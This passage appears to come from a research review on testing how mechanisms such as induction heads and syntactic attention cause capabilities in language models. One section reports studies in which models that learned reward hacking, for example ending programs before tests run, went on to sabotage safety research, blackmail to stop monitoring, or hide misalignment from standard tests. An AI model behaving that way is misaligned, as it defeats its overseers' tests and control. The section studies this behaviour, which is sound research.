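$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss on hidden words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, according to an automatic parser. The weight $\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}$ is the attention between words $i$ and $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\gamma$ is the sum of the largest weight that any head gives the pair in one direction and the largest in the other. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it.

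For suppression, $\lambda$ was 0.001. If the largest weights between "ugly" and "nests" were 0.7 and 0.5, that pair would add 0.0012 to the loss. By this formula, 400 such pairs in one passage would add about 0.5, a lot compared with a usual loss of about 2.

The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. Grammar is accuracy on the sentence pairs, where guessing gives 0.50. GLUE is the average score on several language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning.

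| Model | Loss, 100k | Grammar, 100k | GLUE, 100k | Loss, 300k | Grammar, 300k | GLUE, 300k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.59 | 2.17 | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.76 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.75 |

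Promoting syntactic attention made it form earlier. The jump in grammar came after the attention score began to climb but before it levelled off, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention before it can start to learn grammar. When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, there was no clear jump in either the attention score or grammar.

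The researchers conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the models without it still did better than chance, and the researchers accept that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned. Syntactic attention was therefore necessary for the sudden improvement and the usual accuracy, but apparently not for all of the ability.

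### Whether the penalty harmed grammar by another route

Worse overall performance is unlikely to be the only reason the suppressed models were worse at grammar. Suppression did raise the loss and lower the GLUE score. But at 100,000 steps the promoted models had a higher loss and a lower GLUE score than the suppressed models, and their grammar was still as good as that of the unchanged models. By 300,000 steps the suppressed models had almost caught up on GLUE but not on grammar, although the grammar scores varied a lot between seeds.

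The penalty could also have harmed grammatical performance more directly. Grammatically related words are often close together, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. The models may have lost information about nearby words in general, which they would need for grammar even if no head specialised in grammatical relations. To test this, a researcher could penalise attention between grammatically unrelated words that are equally far apart, adjusting $\lambda$ so that the loss rises by the same amount. If grammatical performance fell as much, the original result would be weak evidence about syntactic attention in particular.

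Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may also affect a factor entangled with syntactic attention. They expect any such factor to be closely associated with syntactic attention, because the penalty targets that attention specifically. They also report that the jump in grammar always came after the jump in syntactic attention, even when they changed when the jump in syntactic attention happened. This supports their account, but lifting the penalty would also restore attention to nearby words, so the order alone can't rule out that this attention led to the jump in grammar.

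### A rival strategy and the benefit of brief suppression

In the suppressed models, the loss fell sharply near step 6,000, well before the usual drop. Chen and colleagues infer that these models learned a rival strategy that syntactic attention normally holds back. The models got better at predicting hidden words first in long stretches of text and only later in short phrases, so the researchers think the rival strategy relies on the meaning of distant words instead of local grammar.

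If syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, delaying it briefly might help the model. The researchers suppressed syntactic attention until a chosen step, then set $\lambda$ to zero. After a short suppression, it formed sooner once $\lambda$ was zero and rose more steeply. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise, and long enough suppression prevented it. Models whose suppression ended around step 6,000, while the rival strategy was forming, did worst on every measure.

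Release at step 3,000 worked best. At 100,000 steps, those models had a loss of 1.75 against 1.77 for the unchanged models, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers chose this version from several by its loss at that same step, which tends to exaggerate an advantage. By 300,000 steps, both groups had a loss of 1.55, and the small differences in the other scores were not significant. Syntactic attention was therefore both a prerequisite for the usual level of grammar and a competitor early in training, in the sense that delaying it helped for a while.

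Models released from suppression later also have less time to recover before a fixed checkpoint. To control for this, the researchers also measured every model 50,000 steps after its release. The overall pattern was the same, so having less time to recover does not explain why longer suppression did more harm.

### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

A researcher can also ask what determines when M forms. Singh and colleagues did this for the induction circuit in their small two-layer networks, which had to label an image using two labelled examples in the prompt. The loss stayed flat for a long time while the network guessed between the two labels, then fell suddenly as the induction heads formed.

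They suspected that several parts of the circuit had to develop together. A simplified version of their argument uses three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product has to reach 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and gradient descent raises $a$ at a rate proportional to

$$(1-abc)\,bc.$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, $a$ initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. Each number can grow only slowly until the others have grown, so the loss stays flat and then drops quickly. If a researcher clamps $b$ and $c$ at 1, the initial rate is 0.9, about 90 times higher, and $a$ approaches 1 along a smooth curve. A sudden drop in loss can therefore come from parts that would each be learned smoothly on their own.

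The researchers tested this on a network with a single second-layer head. They held parts of the circuit at their ideal outputs from the first training step and let the rest learn. In the table, "matching" means finding the right earlier label, including the first layer's part in this, and "copying" means passing that label to the output.

| Part held at its ideal output | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
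| None | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of a first-layer head to the previous token | Almost the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Matching | Smoothly |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's contribution and copying | More smoothly |

They concluded that the timing depends mainly on the first layer's work, the second layer's matching, and copying. Earlier explanations had mostly left out copying because it seemed easy.

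Knowing the parts helped explain why changes in the data delayed the circuit. Matching took longer to learn when the researchers increased the number of image classes, but copying did not, while increasing the number of possible labels made copying take much longer but not matching. Both changes delayed the sudden drop, so the researchers could not have told from its timing alone which part was responsible.

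Clamping also gave a different result from editing checkpoints. When the researchers supplied perfect matching at each checkpoint from a normal run, the ability to copy seemed to appear abruptly. The network learned to copy smoothly when they supplied perfect matching throughout training. This is probably because copying receives little useful training signal in a normal run until matching works, and inserting perfect matching afterwards can't supply the training the network missed.

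Clamping a component requires specifying its output, and copying weights from a trained network is a poor substitute. The researchers gave one network the first-layer weights from each of three trained networks. It learned much faster with the weights from the network with the same starting seed, because the second layer's random starting values suited the directions that this first layer used. Clamping activations also has side effects. Forcing all the first-layer heads to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of them normally help with copying.

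These networks are tiny, and the heads and the ability appear almost together, so the experiments are better evidence for why the circuit forms when it does than for whether the ability depends on it. Researchers could test that dependence with the same tool by clamping M and measuring a separate C, such as few-shot accuracy in a language model.

### Re-weighting the text that produces induction heads

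Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the date of induction heads in a language model by altering how much some tokens counted. Their model had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They first had to work out which tokens encouraged the induction circuit to form, and did so by estimating each head's susceptibility to each token:

$$\chi^{H}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_H(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

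To estimate this, they make small random changes to the weights $w$ of head $H$ around their trained values. $L(w)$ is the overall loss, $\phi_H(w)$ is how far that loss rises above its value at the trained weights, and $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on predicting token $y$ after text $x$. The covariance measures how these quantities vary together. The result estimates how the head would respond if that prediction counted slightly more in training.

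Each token therefore gets 16 numbers, one per head. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The second direction separated tokens that continue a repeated pattern from other tokens. In an abstract about an enzyme, for example, rare biological terms stood out from their second appearance onwards.

If $s$ is a token's score in this direction, with large negative scores for repeated patterns, the weight of its loss was

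$$w = 1 + (a-1)\,\min\!\big(1, \max(0, -s/2)\big).$$

Tokens with a score of 0 or more kept a weight of 1, and those with a score of −2 or less got the weight $a$. The researchers trained four models for each of four values of $a$.

| Weight on repeated patterns | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (unchanged) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier and became stronger |
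| 4 | Formed earlier and became stronger, often three |

This is close to the ideal design, since it moves M's onset forward and also removes M. It is less certain whether the weight of 0 prevented the heads or only delayed them. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the circuit in the original model forms during two stages of training, the later ending at step 17,500. Wang and Murfet trained the new models for only about 20,000 steps, and they describe the result as delaying or preventing the circuit.

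Setting the weight to 0 also had side effects on the heads, which responded somewhat differently to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Loss on ordinary text was highest in these models and lowest in the unchanged ones. For weights of 0 and 2, the loss curves diverged from that of the unchanged models at about the time the circuit normally forms. This is consistent with the circuit affecting the loss, but a model that gets no practice at predicting repeated text would do worse on it regardless of its heads.

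Wang and Murfet did not measure few-shot learning, so their experiment alters the formation of induction heads without testing whether few-shot learning changes too. A study that tested this would have to consider that the same tokens may teach both. If the training loss excludes predictions of a name's second appearance, the model may fail to learn induction heads and, separately, fail to learn other ways of using the earlier text.

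Their other experiment shows the risk of inferring why a change worked. They trained networks to judge whether strings of brackets are valid. The training data contained no invalid strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting. They then tested the networks on the excluded strings to see which rule each had learned. Networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on those strings, and most had learned to count.

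The researchers calculated which examples would make each rule harder to fit and added more of them, always with correct labels. One set of additions reduced accuracy to 0.4%, with all 100 retrained networks using the counting solution. The other set raised accuracy to 49.7%, as predicted, but for a different reason than expected. The researchers had intended to make the counting solution more complex, as measured by how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Instead, the additions made both solutions simpler, and the nesting solution much more so. If the researchers had recorded only the final accuracy, they would have taken it as support for a wrong explanation.

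### Reward hacking and broader misalignment

The same logic applies when M is a learned behaviour. In reinforcement learning on coding problems, a model may learn to pass the tests by cheating (reward hacking), for example by ending the program before any test runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to reward hack went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

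Jose and Stastny replicated both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, eight from an automated audit and two from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, and did not rise in runs that never did. A third factor that produced both hacking and misalignment could also explain this pattern. Two changes to training give stronger evidence. Models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed did not become more misaligned. Models trained with the inoculation prompt learned to hack but ended up about as aligned as models that had never hacked.

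The first change suggests that misalignment in this setting depended on the hacking. But a model that can't cheat on problems with wrong tests may earn little reward and so change little in training, which could also explain the result. The inoculated models avoid this problem because they did earn reward by cheating. Since the same hacking can occur in them without the misalignment, hacking leads to misalignment only through something that the prompt can change.

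Hacking and misalignment therefore seem to be linked through an intermediate step. Jose and Stastny think this step is an association the model already has between cheating and bad conduct, so learning to cheat also makes other bad conduct more likely, unless the prompt has made cheating acceptable.

They tried to change that association before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, defended this view in debate and approved more of its own hacked solutions. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of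 nine, so the probability that these four would have the highest scores by chance is 1 in 126, or about 0.008.

This does not refute the proposed intermediate step, because the documents may have changed what the model said about hacking without changing the association. The documents also made the model learn to hack faster and raised its misalignment on the blackmail scenario before any reinforcement learning. In another experiment, documents that linked hacking with particular ethical views produced models that hacked and held those views. The researchers conclude that such documents can add a new association more reliably than they override an old one.

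The separation the prompt achieves may also be incomplete. A third group, Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour such as insecure code, usually without reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompts removed the misalignment on standard questions, but it returned when the test prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the test prompt meant the opposite. The misalignment was less frequent but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, which are the conditions closest to reinforcement learning. The prompt may therefore have weakened the tendency to misbehave while also teaching the models when to do so.

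### Suppression that leaks

Hidden misalignment is one example of leaking, where a change stops a behaviour from showing up in tests without removing it from the model. Dubiński and colleagues also diluted the bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training examples. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, like those in the code examples, the rate was 25.0%. A researcher using only the standard questions would have concluded that the model had never learned the behaviour.

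Mechanisms can leak in a similar way. A penalty acts on a measurement of M, and training may lower that measurement by changing M into a form it misses. For example, the penalty on syntactic attention measures direct links between related words, so a model might pass the same information through a third word. The researcher should test for M with a method the penalty does not use, on both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training text. If C survives and M may have leaked, the result does not show that C can exist without M.

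Sometimes the suppression works and another mechanism takes over, as in the networks with only one second-layer head. The full network may still have first gained its ability from its strongest head, even though the others could replace it. When a model has two routes to C, blocking one shows that C does not require it, but not which route a normal run takes. Checkpoints and ablations of the normal run are better evidence of which route it took.

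If the capability still appears, but later, the result is also ambiguous. The model may have had to learn it by a slower route, or the suppression may have slowed all its learning, in which case unrelated abilities should appear later too.

### Matched controls

The control should share the changed run's starting weights and data, but it also needs its own change, because an unmodified run can't show how much harm any intervention of that size would do. For the bracket heads, the researcher could penalise attention to another character at the same average distance. This penalty should raise overall loss by about as much as the one on the bracket heads.

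If M is useful, suppressing it raises the loss, and a control matched on overall loss may have to damage the model badly to raise it as much. It is safer to run two controls, one with the same $\lambda$ and one with the same increase in loss. If the bracket ability suffers much more when M is suppressed than in either control, the case that it needed the heads is strong.

Testing several strengths of suppression is more informative than testing one. If a weak penalty halves the heads' attention to the right bracket and delays C slightly, while a strong one removes that attention and prevents C, then the harm to C grows as M shrinks. If C fails at every strength, even where M is intact, the penalty is probably harming C directly. Promotion is also a useful check. Chen and colleagues' promoted models had worse general scores but good grammar, so worse general performance does not by itself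 explain bad grammar. Suppression alone could not have ruled out that explanation.

Each condition also needs several seeds. Jose and Stastny used four or five per condition. With only one seed each, they could have compared the closest results from the two groups, 0.36 and 0.37, and seen almost no difference.

### Cost at large scale

A full experiment with a normal run, an early M, a late M, no M and a matched control, at five seeds each, takes 25 training runs. This is easy for the smallest networks. Singh and colleagues trained each of theirs in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. They estimate that a clamped run takes about three times as much compute per iteration as testing checkpoints, though it may need far fewer iterations because the isolated parts learn quickly.

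The intervention can take more computation than the training. Wang and Murfet needed about 7.7 billion forward passes to work out the token weights, roughly 500 times the 15 million or so needed to train the model. They expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the optimal amount of training computation grows with the square of model size, while the computation needed to measure a checkpoint grows in proportion to model size. They have not tested this at scale, and suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

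Researchers can save much of the compute by stopping early when M and C both appear early. If M normally appears at step 3,000 of a 143,000-step Pythia run and C at step 5,000, running each version to step 10,000 takes 7% of the compute of a full run. That is long enough to detect a delay of up to 5,000 steps, but too short to show whether the difference lasts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, brief suppression still seemed beneficial at 100,000 steps but not at 300,000.

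The later a capability arises in the training pipeline, the less compute it takes to test its origins by changing the training run. Jose and Stastny could run a 70-billion-parameter model through several conditions because each run began from a finished model and lasted 24 steps of reinforcement learning. For capabilities that arise during the pretraining of large models, most researchers have to run the experiment on small models and use the large model's checkpoints to check whether events occur in the same order.

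## A full case: did induction heads give rise to in-context learning?

Since 2022, other researchers have used checkpoints, ablations and changes to training to test the proposal by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Whether the proposal holds depends on what "in-context learning" means. The term can mean copying a sequence from earlier in the text, predicting tokens better as the text gets longer, or, most commonly now, doing a task from a few examples in the prompt.

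### A jump shared by many models

Olsson and colleagues tested checkpoints from 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, using one training run per model. At each checkpoint they scored every head on repeated random tokens and measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. In one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, the difference never grew much.

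The models' predictions also changed in the way copying would change them. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they got better at finishing "The Dursleys" when the phrase had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the previous two times. A general improvement in prediction would not explain that mistake.

The onsets of induction heads and in-context learning can be dated much more precisely in the small models than in the large ones. The small models had 200 checkpoints, about 50 million tokens apart. The large models had 14 or 15, each after twice as many steps as the last, so most of them have only one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at about 4.3 billion. Both onsets can therefore be placed only within nearly the same interval, which leaves their order unresolved. Olsson and colleagues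 acknowledge that the two changes occurring together is weaker evidence when there are only 15 checkpoints.

The researchers also looked for a shared cause and found no scheduled change in training that explained the jump. In the small models, however, the jump came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. They were more concerned that the models might have learned at that point to combine attention heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that use the context.

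### Changing the architecture and removing the heads

To go beyond dates, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. An induction head normally needs an earlier head to record, at each position, which token came before. The researchers built this information into the keys that heads use to match positions. If $k_j$ is a head's key at position $j$, they replaced it with

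$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. A single head can then find the token that followed an earlier A without help from another layer.

When attention keys could include the previous token, one-layer models formed induction heads and showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning. In two-layer models, both happened earlier than usual. Changing when induction heads formed during training therefore also changed when in-context learning improved. The one-layer result also counts against the idea that learning to combine layers caused both, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine. But keys that include the previous token could also support other ways of using the context. The change made less difference to larger models, and the researchers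 rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

They then ablated heads at checkpoints throughout training. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the improvement with context came from induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. The evidence was weaker in small models with feed-forward layers, because attention heads can also affect the output through those layers. In one of these models, removing an induction head changed the score in the opposite direction. The researchers did no ablations on the large models.

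### From small models to large ones

For the large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on examples and on the models' similarity to the small ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that passed the random-token test also did more abstract matching. One head attended from a German sentence to the words that should come next in the English and French versions. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on the kinds of words in the line, and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind.

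These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy exact text, but they don't show how much of in-context learning the heads account for. The researchers' ratings reflect this limitation.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
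| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also thought their claim was safer for the time of the jump than for the end of training, because the mechanisms behind the score can change while it stays at 0.4. The score is also about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, which they could not fully explain. Large models are generally much better at few-shot tasks, so we should doubt that the score measures few-shot ability.

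Two kinds of later evidence seemed to confirm the 2022 proposal. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer to 19 numbers that change during training. Three of them grew much larger than the rest and together formed an induction head, whose emergence drove the fall in the loss. But the network only had to find the right label in the prompt, so this is evidence about copying. The other evidence came from ablating finished language models. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still cites a study by Crosbie and Shutova as corroborating the proposal, because ablating the strongest induction heads significantly lowered performance on a range of language and pattern-recognition tasks.

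### Function vector heads

By then, two other groups had found a different candidate. On a few-shot prompt, some attention heads output a representation of the task the examples show, such as giving a word's opposite. If a researcher averages these outputs over many prompts for the same task and adds the result to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model can often still do the task. The average is called a function vector, and the heads that supply it are called function vector heads.

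Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head $a$, they took its average output $\bar a^t$ on prompts for task $t$. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the average:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

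Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. If the shuffled prompt reads "hot: small, big: cold, tall:", and inserting the head's average output raises the probability of "short" from 0.05 to 0.30, the head scores 0.25 on that prompt.

The researchers compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score. Each group had about 20 heads in the largest Pythia model they tested and one in the smallest. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The scores were still related, since function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

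This relation can make an ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they ablated random heads, as in the study by Crosbie and Shutova. But removing more induction heads also removed more function vector heads, so they repeated the ablations with the top 2% of function vector heads left in place. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size.

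They also measured the score from 2022, reversing its sign so that higher is better and renaming it the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot learning. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads lowered this measure more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Crosbie and Shutova measured task performance, so the choice of measure can't explain their result, but the overlap between the two kinds of head can.

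Because the experiment leaves out heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads, it can't assign them to either mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the harm from removing those heads to their function vector behaviour. This is a reasonable reading, since removing function vector heads with little induction behaviour also does harm, but ablating the overlapping heads removes both behaviours at once.

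### What eight checkpoints can decide

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000, a gap wide enough for eight checkpoints to establish the order. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same order in models that the researchers made deeper during training by copying layers.

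Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, and kept improving gradually. It was already rising before function vector heads were visible, so those heads probably did not produce the first improvement, even though the finished models depend on them. But the test for function vector heads may detect them late, because it measures how much a head's output raises the probability of the right answer, which depends on whether later layers can use that output. A head might represent the task at step 4,000 but score close to zero because later layers can't use its output yet. Copying the later layers' weights from a late checkpoint into an early one could test this.

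The order in which induction heads and the first few-shot improvement appeared remains unresolved. Testing more of Pythia's checkpoints would narrow the intervals after step 1,000, but Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

Individual heads also changed roles. Many heads that ended as function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Heads that ended as induction heads never had high function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about this:

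- **Induction heads are an early version of function vector heads.** The model learns the simpler mechanism first, and a better one then grows out of it and replaces it. This fits the changes of role, the later date and the fact that function vector heads usually sit in deeper layers. It doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had a high induction score.
- **Function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism.** A head's induction score falls because its attention is now spread over several jobs. This explains why the two scores are related. But ablating function vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm, which would be surprising if the combination were what mattered.

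Both conjectures predict that a head's induction score falls as its function vector score rises, so more checkpoints alone would not distinguish them. Ablating a head after its induction score has fallen might distinguish them, because a head that combines mechanisms should still contribute to copying. More checkpoints could help explain the exceptions to the first conjecture, since a head whose induction score rose and fell between two of the eight checkpoints would appear never to have been an induction head.

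Neither the ablations nor the checkpoints show whether a model needs an induction stage to learn few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that future work test this by removing induction heads during training.

### Copying words instead of tokens

The heads that translate between languages raise a further problem, because they don't copy tokens. A French word and its English translation can have different numbers of tokens, so a head that copies one token at a time would have trouble translating between them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words, which they call concept induction heads.

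Their test uses words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They first ran a prompt in which the word had appeared earlier and was about to appear again, and saved each head's output just before the second occurrence. They then patched that output into a prompt that ended in "w" but had not included the word, and measured whether "ax" became more likely. Because the output was saved before the model read the "w", a head that raises the probability of "ax" is probably carrying the whole word. Such heads tended to attend to the last token of the earlier word, whereas ordinary induction heads attended to the next token to copy.

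In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept induction heads lowered accuracy at translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect the model's ability to copy nonsense. Ablating ordinary induction heads destroyed that ability and left the tasks that depend on meaning intact. The model could still copy real English words after either ablation, because it could use the other type of head. After researchers ablated 32 ordinary induction heads in Llama-3-8b, the model wrote a shorter, equivalent version of a piece of Python code instead of copying it exactly. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

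This partly supports the broader hypothesis of 2022, which included heads that match and copy things that are only similar. However, the heads that mattered for meaning were mostly not the ones that did well at copying random tokens, the test that defined an induction head in 2022. Extending the definition to include them would make it easier to defend the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning, but would also change the claim. Feucht and colleagues also found that some concept induction heads in OLMo-2-7b had first scored highly at copying tokens. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and it doesn't show that the heads had to copy tokens first.

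### Training without a reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports the kind of experiment that Yin and Steinhardt had asked for. The method is called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It ignores the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice in a passage, HAPAX ignores the loss on the second "Dursley" because the pair has occurred before, but it still counts the loss on a "Dursley" that follows a new word.

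They trained one 1-billion-parameter model in this way and another in the normal way, both with Pythia's settings and the same seed. Training ran for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens, and the masking removed 31.7% of those tokens from the loss. By the end, the masked model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads scored above 80% on the test for induction-style attention, compared with only one in the masked model. That head formed gradually over 1,800 steps instead of suddenly.

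Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot learning on 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to generate the answer, such as a country's capital, instead of picking it out of the input. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one can still appear among the examples by chance. The team therefore also tested prompts whose examples never included the right answer.

| Test | Normal model | Masked model |
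|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 abstractive tasks, step 19,900 | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, right answer never shown | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the examples never showed the right answer, both models began to improve at similar times. In two more pairs of runs with different seeds, both models scored below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. In the normal runs, the sudden jump in token-loss difference had peaked by about step 1,600, so the models learned to copy well before they improved on the abstractive tasks. The masked runs suggest that copying came first because it is easier to learn, not because the abstractive tasks depend on it.

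To test whether the amount of masking alone harmed copying, the researchers trained a model with the same number of tokens masked at random. At step 5,000 it repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the normal model, so the loss of copying came from the choice of masked tokens. Training of this control stopped at step 5,000, so it doesn't cover the final scores on the abstractive tasks.

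The main result comes from only one seed per condition. The other two seeds gave similar patterns but used different hardware and number formats. A single pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also gave a consistent result, with the masked model scoring 25.2% and the normal one 23.0% on the standard prompts. All the models were far from fully trained by Pythia's standard, and many of their scores were very low. At 1 billion parameters, for example, the masked model averaged 6.1% on translation and the normal model 4.3%. The results therefore apply to the early stages of fairly simple few-shot skills.

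### What the masking also taught

HAPAX removes the reward for copying, but it also penalizes copying. The loss counts a token only if the pair it completes has not appeared before. So when the current token has occurred earlier, the continuation an induction head would copy is wrong wherever the loss counts the prediction. A model can lower its loss by learning to avoid whatever followed the current token last time. Two results suggest that this happened. The masked model became worse at repeating natural text as training went on. Also, among its ten heads with the most induction-like attention, six lowered the probability of the token an induction head would copy, compared with two in the normal model.

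This affects the comparison in which the masked model did better. Sentiment classification has two possible answers, positive and negative, so if the examples never show the right one, all five show the wrong one. A model that has learned to avoid repetition can then choose correctly without understanding the sentence, and a model that tends to copy will fail. At 2.8 billion parameters, the masked model's accuracy on sentiment rose from 28.8% on standard prompts to 86.7% when the examples excluded the right answer. The 22.1% and 15.1% in the table therefore probably overstate the masked model's advantage, and they are poor evidence that induction heads hold back abstractive learning.

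Tasks with many possible answers avoid most of this problem because the right answer seldom appears in the examples. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, such as plurals and antonyms, the masked model scored about 40% and the normal model about 30% on both kinds of prompt. On capitals, the masked model scored 42.3% and the normal model 29.6% on standard prompts. These results suggest that losing most of its copying did not prevent the masked model from learning abstractive tasks, though they don't show that copying does harm.

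The result was less reassuring with a stricter mask, which also ignored the loss on tokens that merely resembled a repeated pair. This excluded 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and cut random repetition by 89%. When the examples never showed the right answer, this model scored 12.8% on the abstractive tasks, below the normal model's 15.1%. The model may have lost too much useful practice, as Şahin and colleagues suggest, since the stricter mask deliberately covers more tokens than copying could explain. Or the weaker mask may have left just enough induction for abstractive learning. The random control masked only about a third of the tokens, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

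Some induction-like attention remained even under the milder masking. To test one possible reason, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer whose heads record the previous token, from the normal model at step 5,000, and patched it into the same model at its random starting point. The highest induction-style attention score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads therefore start with a slight tendency to match in this way, and the model would learn the previous-token information they need anyway, because it is useful for other purposes.

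They also tried two ways of suppressing the heads directly, and both failed. They penalised the attention pattern of induction heads on ordinary text, but the model learned to copy from a position one token further along. In a smaller model, they reset any head that began to behave like an induction head, and the model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. These failures are why they changed what training rewarded instead.

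### Replies in 2026

The strongest defence of the original link is by Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They looked for the training samples that did most to build a particular head. If $\theta_h$ is the head's weights, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ the loss on sample $z$, and $f$ a measure of how well the head performs its function, they estimated the sample's influence as

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f.$$

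The two gradients show whether training on the sample moves the head's weights in a direction that changes $f$, and $H$ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The samples that most influenced induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and long strings of repeated characters.

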